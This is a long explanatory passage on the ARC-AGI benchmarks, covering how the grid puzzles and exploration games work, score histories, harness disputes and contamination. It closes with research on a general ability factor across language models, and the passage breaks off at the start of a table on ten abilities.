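Altered versions of well-known problems can expose a fixed habit, but they still start from something familiar. Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, to test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle uses coloured grids and has its own rule. The ARC Prize foundation now maintains the puzzles, keeps some of them secret and runs a yearly competition. It calls the original version ARC-AGI-1 and the harder version it released in 2025 ARC-AGI-2.

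### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. Grids have at most 30 × 30 cells, in up to ten colours. Solvers have two attempts, and an answer counts only if the grid's size and every cell are correct.

This invented puzzle is a simplified version of one in ARC-AGI-2. In each pair of grids, the first has a key at the top, made of coloured blocks with holes in them, and some grey shapes below it. The second grid is the same except that the grey shapes have different colours.

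| | Key | Grey shapes | Their colours in the second grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | red block with one hole, green block with two | a ring and a figure 8 | the ring is red, the 8 is green |
| Pair 2 | blue block with one hole, red block with two | a large ring, a small ring and a figure 8 | both rings are blue, the 8 is red |
| Test | blue block with one hole, yellow block with two, green block with three | a square frame, a figure 8 and a shape with three holes | ? |

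In both pairs, each grey shape takes the colour of the block that has the same number of holes. The first pair alone could also fit a rule that rings always turn red, but in the second pair they turn blue. Under the hole-matching rule, the frame in the test turns blue, the figure 8 turns yellow and the shape with three holes turns green.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading AI systems had major difficulty with symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the puzzle itself. Other puzzles in the set combine several rules, or need many steps that each depend on the one before. In one of these, the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outlines.

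The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which children typically have by age four. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that small numbers of things can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical or connected. The list may be incomplete. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that several puzzles also need logical operations such as AND and OR, which Chollet doesn't mention.

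### Secret puzzles and human scores

Anyone can download the public puzzles, so a high score on them may come from memory. ARC-AGI-2 also has 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private ones, which means sending those puzzles to the companies' servers, where they might leak. It uses the private ones for the final scores in its competition, whose entries run without an internet connection.

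To find out how hard the puzzles are for people, ARC Prize paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. They got 62% of their 13,405 attempts right and spent a little over two minutes on a typical one. Neither their occupation nor their experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did.

Charts often give the human score as 100%, which is misleading. It means that at least one person solved each puzzle, which ARC Prize guaranteed by dropping puzzles that fewer than two people could solve. The average person scores 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A system that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore scores higher than the average person, although a group of people could solve puzzles that it misses.

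### From 20% to 91%

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. By early 2024 developers had scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score had risen to only about 34%. This was good evidence that making models larger would not be enough. During the 2024 competition the record rose to 55.5%, thanks to methods that adapt to each puzzle while solving it.

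In December 2024, a preview version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle. These results showed that language models could solve most of the puzzles if they did enough reasoning first. Because of the cost, the results were much weaker evidence that the models could learn efficiently. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

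ARC-AGI-1 also had flaws that made high scores less impressive. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force, so nearly half the test didn't require much abstraction. All four competitions also used the same 100 private puzzles. Entrants received roughly 10,000 scores on them, which they could have used to tune their systems to those puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles are larger and harder to solve by brute force. The released o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second, and the winning entry of 2024 fell from 56% to 2.5%. Chollet's team regards any score below 5% as noise. People also find the second version harder, but their average falls only from 76% to 60%. The systems' skill at the first version hardly carried over to the second.

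Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | How it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | commercial model |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the competition winner | 24.03% | offline, on limited hardware |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | commercial model |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | 54% | commercial model |
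| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's entry, the competition winner | 91.25% | offline, on limited hardware |

Chen's score won the Grand Prize. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports the score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams passed the 85% target.

The rise from 24% to 91% came without better test hardware. In both years, entries had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle, which is about as long as people take. But later entrants could build on much better open models, which other companies had trained at great expense.

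### How the successful systems work

Many systems try to solve each puzzle by writing a program that should convert the first grid of each pair into the second. They run the program on the example pairs and reject it if any output is wrong. In the puzzle with the key, a program that colours every ring red would pass the first pair and fail the second. A program that counts holes and looks up the colour would pass both, so the system would run it on the test grid.

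The early entries tried huge numbers of combinations of ready-made operations. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, shows that a more selective search can still solve some puzzles without a neural network. Their system scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. It favors short programs because a long one can fit the examples by accident.

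Most of the newer systems have a language model write the programs. The model can propose a sensible rule straight away, so it needs far fewer attempts. When a program gets an example wrong, the system gives the model the result and prompts it to improve the program. ARC Prize calls this cycle a refinement loop.

Poetiq's software works like this and also combines the answers from several runs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Some of the flexibility in such a system comes from the software, which sends the model feedback when its rule fails and makes it try again. A person sorting cards gets similar feedback from the examiner, but has to decide alone what to do about it.

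*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open language model. Several agents write and test programs independently, and another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Much of the work went into compressing the model to fit on the competition's hardware. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices rather than any single idea.

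Another approach, test-time training, changes a network's weights while it works on a puzzle. The system uses the puzzle's own pairs as training examples, then answers with the adjusted network. Since three pairs are very few, developers also make altered copies. Rotating and mirroring the grids turns one puzzle into eight, and swapping colours produces many more. The winning entries of 2024 and 2025 both used test-time training. NVARC, the 2025 winner, adapted a model with 4 billion weights and also relied heavily on artificial puzzles for practice.

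Some researchers do without a pre-trained model altogether and train a small network from scratch:

| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| An entry in the 2026 competition | 76 million | no score reported | 35.69% |

CompressARC starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. It looks for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, on the principle that the right answer should make the puzzle simpler to describe. The Tiny Recursive Model makes a first guess and then improves it up to 16 times. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that did about as well as the Tiny Recursive Model after training for an hour and a half on one graphics card.

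These networks can only do grid puzzles, yet the Tiny Recursive Model's 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is about twice what Claude 3.7, a general-purpose model, scored in early 2025 (on a different set of puzzles). A good score on this test is therefore not enough to show that a system has general intelligence, at least in the sense of being able to do many kinds of task.

### Right answers from unintended rules

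A solver can also find the right grid without finding the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute investigated this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". In 2023 the group found that GPT-4 did much worse than people on such puzzles. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three reasoning models and asked each one to state its rule as well as give an answer. They then judged whether the rule fitted the examples and whether it captured the intended idea.

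Models usually receive the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer in the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest of them. This happened to give the right answer, although the order of the numbers means nothing.

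The table shows the results when the models could run Python code. People saw only pictures.

| | Right answers from numbers | Right answers from pictures | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule | Intended rule found from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 27% (numbers) | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 27% (numbers) | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 19% (numbers) | 14.4% |
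| People | not tested | 73% | 7% (pictures) | not comparable |

When the puzzles were given as numbers, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but this overstated its ability to abstract, because about a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one. With pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid, so their scores understated their ability.

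The gap between o3 (27%) and people (7%) is less certain than those figures suggest. The researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's right answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%. People might also have used the order of the numbers if they had seen numbers instead of colours. A model's stated rule may not be how it found its answer, though the rules matched the answers in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

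An unintended rule matters most when it fails on another grid, but many ARC puzzles have just one test grid, so a rule that happens to work there can go unnoticed. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates puzzles of the same kind, and gave each of 1,600 new puzzles ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

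If the model had either found the right rule for a puzzle or solved none of its grids, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in 1% of them. The real figure lies between the two, which suggests that the model often had a partly correct rule or made mistakes in applying its rule. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test people or the strongest commercial models on these puzzles, so the result doesn't show how well they would do.

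### What the models had seen before

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or very similar ones, get into a model's training data. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but a model can still learn from the public puzzles what the secret ones are likely to look like.

ARC Prize found signs of this while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colour code, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model's training. They believe this helps models on both versions of the test, but they can't tell how much, or whether the companies included the data deliberately.

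Many language models also do considerably worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, according to Poetiq's analysis in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models have come to depend too much on the usual way of writing the grids as numbers.

This undermines one of Chollet's original aims, that nobody should be able to prepare for the test. As with Raven's matrices, solvers learn from practice which kinds of rule to look for, and a model may have practised on both the public puzzles and artificial ones its developers generated.

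Familiarity with the format can't fully explain the high scores, however. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, yet scores stayed low for years. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in the same format, o3 scored only 3%. The systems that now score around 90% must be doing more than recognising the type of puzzle, because each private puzzle has its own rule and a wrong rule usually produces a wrong grid.

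There is also some evidence that models form general ideas about these puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules and layouts were quite different. In 73% of comparisons, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of another puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. They haven't shown that the model uses this information to find its answers, which would require changing the activity and seeing whether the answers change.

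The 2026 winners are easier to check than commercial models because they had to publish their code. When a system writes programs, researchers can read the rule it used and run it on new grids instead of relying on the model's own explanation. Until someone does this on a large scale, the 91.25% score is strong evidence that AI can work out new rules from a few examples in a familiar format, but much weaker evidence that it would do as well in an unfamiliar one.

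The format also leaves out part of what people do when they face something new. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* points out that every puzzle has a single correct answer, which the solver can find without exploration. The puzzle provides all the information needed, whereas a person learning an unfamiliar game or machine usually has to try things to find out how it works.

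## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test exploration, which its grid puzzles leave out. The player gets a simple video game without instructions and has to play it to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

### What the player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists seven possible actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Each game uses some or all of these. The game waits for the player's move, so quick reactions don't help. The screen never shows letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and colours don't have their conventional meanings, such as green for "go". Language models receive each grid as text, with a short prompt saying they are playing a game and should try to win.

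In an invented game of this kind, the first level shows a red square, a grey post in a narrow corridor and a yellow frame at the far end. The player presses a few keys and finds that they move the square. The square turns yellow when it touches the post, and the level ends when the square enters the frame. In the second level the frame is blue, and two posts stand off to the side. Moving the square straight into the frame now does nothing. The player has to work out that the square must match the frame's colour, and then find which post turns it blue.

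The real games have at least six levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The first level is easy enough that random key presses sometimes win it, but ARC Prize rejected later levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. It also treated two games as too similar if one program that could play both was at most half as long as the separate programs for each game combined.

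ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, while ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for its competition. Models could prepare for the earlier secret grid puzzles by practising on the public ones, so ARC Prize made the secret games harder than the public games, with mostly different mechanics.

### How the score works

ARC Prize compares how many actions a system and a person need to finish a level:

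level score = min(1.15, human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

The baseline comes from people who finished the level the first time they played the game. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 26, 30 and 45 actions. ARC Prize uses the upper median, which here is the third-best result, so the baseline is 30. A model that takes 40 actions scores (30 ÷ 40)², or about 56%. A model that takes 60 scores 25%, and one that never finishes scores 0.

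Later levels count for more. In a shortened game with five levels, a model might do as follows:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.5625 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 35 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 3.19 ÷ 15, or 21%, for this game. The final result is the average over all games.

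Only moves in the game count as actions, and a system can think for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures how much experience the system needs in the game, which is part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It doesn't measure how much computation the system uses or how much it practised on similar games beforehand.

A low score can come from inefficient play or from unfinished levels. A model that finishes every level but always needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and so might one that plays as efficiently as people but gets stuck halfway through most games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because finishing that slowly would earn at most 4% for the level. However, a model that is stopped early also loses the chance to do better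 on later levels.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games without instructions. Each attempt could last up to 30 minutes, and the median was 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game finished.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. As with the grid puzzles, "100%" therefore means only that some people could solve each game, although six or more of the ten solved many of the games. The baseline is also fairly demanding, because it excludes everyone who didn't finish the level.

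The average person scores much less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% follows from the way ARC Prize chose the games. People would probably score even lower on the secret games, which are harder than the public ones.

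### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

These are the leading scores on the semi-private games between March and September 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

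In March, leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored even lower than Claude Opus 4.6. By then, models were solving most of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, so the low scores were good evidence that working out a rule from given examples is easier for them than exploring.

Many models still show that gap. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% in October. A high score on the grid puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will do when it has to find things out for itself.

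Some of the progress may have come from practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that, unlike earlier models, Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that it saw the secret ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's earlier Fable 5, which suggests a narrower improvement. Companies publish too little about their training for anyone to tell how much this kind of practice matters.

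### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The team wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, then had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and look for patterns across games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* also covers the analysis.

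One failure was holding on to a wrong idea about how a game worked. In the invented game, a player who passes the first level without noticing the change of colour may conclude that reaching the frame is enough, and could then bump into the blue frame again and again in the second level. This looks like perseveration, as does an agent's repeated use of a broken scheduling tool. The technical report attributes the gap between models and people partly to weak exploration and trouble revising hypotheses.

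Forgetting could produce some of the same behaviour, as it can when people take card-sorting tests. OpenAI found that the test software had been discarding its models' private reasoning after every move. A model that can't see why it rejected an idea may well return to it. The recorded runs are therefore good evidence that the models played badly, but weaker evidence that they were rigid.

Trouble with the visual format may also have contributed to the low scores. *ARC-AGI-3* expresses confidence that the format was not the limiting factor, since one model scored 97.1% on a variant of a public game once it had the right software. But *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public games in a text-based framework, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five. The same model had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games in March. People's advantage in efficiency also disappeared in the text versions.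 The comparison isn't exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and their logic had to be changed. Still, the results suggest that some of the difficulty came from reading the grids rather than from learning the rules.

### What Astra did differently

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept very compact notes, reducing a game to objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In one game with coloured parts that extend and retract, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another, it noted the turn, where it was, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Other models had kept similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

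With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even in games it finished, but this was true only of systems that try huge numbers of moves.

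This result is among the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. The games were secret, most of their mechanics don't appear in the public set, and Astra couldn't have won by trying everything. The result doesn't show that Astra's training as a whole was efficient, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games it had practised on. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

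### The dispute over harnesses

Language models have no memory of a game beyond what the harness gives them. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, OpenAI examined the harness and found two problems. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible reply. It also dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold only about 40 grids.

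OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that the standard harness understated what the model could do.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it tests every model the same way, without company-specific settings, so that the comparison is fair. The technical report had also argued more broadly against special harnesses, because they can contain human intelligence. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on the public games. Help can also be less obvious. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus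 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but stayed at 0% on another.

An elaborate harness can raise a model's score enormously. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harness called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks whether the program reproduces everything that has happened so far, and corrects it if it doesn't. Once the program works, the model can plan by trying moves in it, without using up actions in the real game.

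The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore has three very different scores on the 25 public games:

| Harness | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness in July | Nothing; it discards private reasoning and the oldest moves | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | Keeps the reasoning and summarises old material | 38.3% |
| Schema | Has the model write, test and use a program of the game | 95.35% |

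Schema scored about 99% with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both of its scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which it scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the secret ones, and anyone can study them while building a harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OpenClaw, an agent harness with memory and the ability to run code, at only 5.2% on the same games, so giving a model more tools is evidently not enough to produce a high score.

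ARC Prize's objection applies much better to Schema than to OpenAI's two settings. Schema gives the model instructions for investigating an unknown game, so its designers deserve some of the credit for how flexibly the model plays. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning doesn't add any guidance on how to play. The people in San Francisco could remember why they had made their last move, so the comparison is less fair when the model can't.

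The distinction may matter less for newer models. Astra built its own tools for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find paths, fight, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This resembles the method Schema's designers prescribed. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such tools.

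By September, ARC Prize was running Astra with both kinds of harness. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserved its private reasoning and summarised long conversations. These are some of the results on the semi-private games:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
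| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, so Astra could clearly work out the games. Its main difficulty with the standard harness was retaining what it had already learned. Oddly, at the two lowest settings in the table, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it wrote more of its thinking in the notes that the harness kept.

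ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, which it says measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to handle. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. People choosing a system for real work will usually care more about the Provider Adapter score, if the product they use has the same features.

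The latest results, published between October and December, still depend heavily on the harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Higher reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal reports the standard scores and says that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got their higher scores with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize lists Claude at 97.7% without naming the harness, which was presumably also the Provider Adapter. It also lists Gemini 4 Carbon, another version of Google's model, at 99.1%. Claude leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter.

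### Competition entries on a single graphics card

The ARC Prize 2026 competition had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, in which entries ran on limited hardware without an internet connection. Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa Labs had also won a small preview competition in 2025 with 12.58%, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of games. Its 2025 system used a network to predict which actions would change the screen, and mostly explored as many possibilities as it could to find a winning combination.

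Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, shows how an offline system can deal with forgetting. Frieder ran an open language model on one graphics card for nine hours. Each agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which it can still read when the earlier part of the game no longer fits into the model's input. The list of rejected ideas helps the agent avoid returning to a theory that has already failed. The system didn't train on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in those files and in the model's input.

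Fox and co-authors won first place for the best paper with a related method. Their system keeps a complete record of the model's observations and actions, which the model can search with code. Both methods address memory at least as much as reasoning.

### What the games leave out

OpenAI announced that Astra had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for declaring the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said when it launched the benchmark that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this when it published Astra's scores, although it called them a major milestone.

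Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a player can often settle a question about the rules with one good experiment. A manager who changes a shop's prices and sees sales fall can't be nearly as sure of the cause. The games are also closed, meaning that each has fixed rules and a definite way to win. Astra had to discover both, but it didn't have to decide which goals were worth pursuing.

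ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than discovering a designer's rules.

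## Measuring breadth across many abilities

The games in ARC-AGI-3 all test one kind of skill, working out an unfamiliar game, so they don't show whether a system can handle many kinds of task. Researchers have studied that in two ways. Some compare many models on the same tests and look for a general factor like g. Others list the abilities that make up general intelligence and score a single system on each.

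### A general factor across models

Ilić and Gignac took their data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. In March 2024 it had scores for 3,862 language models, but many were close copies of one another. Removing models that were too similar left 591. The 12 tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. One question was about what a woman would do next with a dog that was running away from its bath.

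Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

The tests explain part of the difference from people. Models don't get tired, so their tests can be very long, which makes the scores more reliable. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good test battery for people. None used shapes or spatial puzzles, and two of the three meant to measure fluid reasoning were made up of math problems.

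Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". An intelligence test is supposed to present something new, but much of the material may have been in a language model's training data. In that case the factor would measure achievement, as a school exam does. Gignac had argued in an earlier paper that achievement was probably the better description, but he and Ilić leave the question open in this study.

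In 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Scores on their own picture puzzles, modelled on Raven's matrices, barely correlated (0.09) with the average of the standard benchmarks. The same puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had both scores. A different choice of benchmarks might therefore have produced a weaker factor.

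### Why the factor may not be g

Language models learn from much the same internet text. If one developer collects more of it or cleans it better, its model may improve at history, law and programming. Scores in these subjects would then correlate across models because of the training data, even if each model used separate processes for each subject.

Time can also create a correlation. Developers build each generation of models to beat the last one, so later models are better at nearly everything. The following invented scores show how much this can matter:

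| Generation | Model | Translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | A | 20 | 20 |
| Older | B | 20 | 40 |
| Older | C | 40 | 20 |
| Older | D | 40 | 40 |
| Newer | E | 60 | 60 |
| Newer | F | 60 | 80 |
| Newer | G | 80 | 60 |
| Newer | H | 80 | 80 |

The correlation between translation and arithmetic scores is 0 among the older models and also among the newer ones. But across all eight models it is 0.8, and the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren for the same reason, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

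Krakauer tested how much of the factor release dates explain in real models. He took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks and subtracted the scores predicted by their release dates. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive, so release dates explain only part of the factor. Models released in the same month can still differ in size and training data quality, which affect many tests at once. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of weights in a model correlated at 0.54 with its general ability.

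### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer also calculated the factor separately for four periods, using tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

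His explanation is that companies at first all took the same approach, training larger models of the same type on more data, which improved all abilities together. Then they began to specialise and released reasoning models that were especially good at hard mathematics and science.

This may be right, but the 64% is very weak evidence for it. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to see what chance would produce, and about one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more. With only four models, a result that high would occur by chance more often. He acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a statistical test. The best models were also approaching full marks on some benchmarks by then, which leaves little variation to correlate.

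The drop between the two middle periods is better supported. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. Once he removed the factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and he concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, removing the factor makes negative correlations almost inevitable. It is roughly like subtracting each model's average score from its results, after which those above and below average have to cancel out. With five tests, this alone should make the remaining correlations average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pattern is still of some interest, since results in competition mathematics continued to track those in graduate-level science, and results in school arithmetic those in programming.

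Even a strong general factor is weak evidence of breadth. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample averaged 72% on the common-sense test but only 18% on a set of school arithmetic problems. The factor helps predict which models will do better on a new test, but a tester needs a profile of a model's scores across different abilities to find out what that model can and can't do.

### Ten abilities and one total

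Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop that theory, is a co-author. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the machine version of the list leaves out six physical or sensory abilities and splits long-term memory into storing and retrieving information.

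Each of the ten remaining abilities is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
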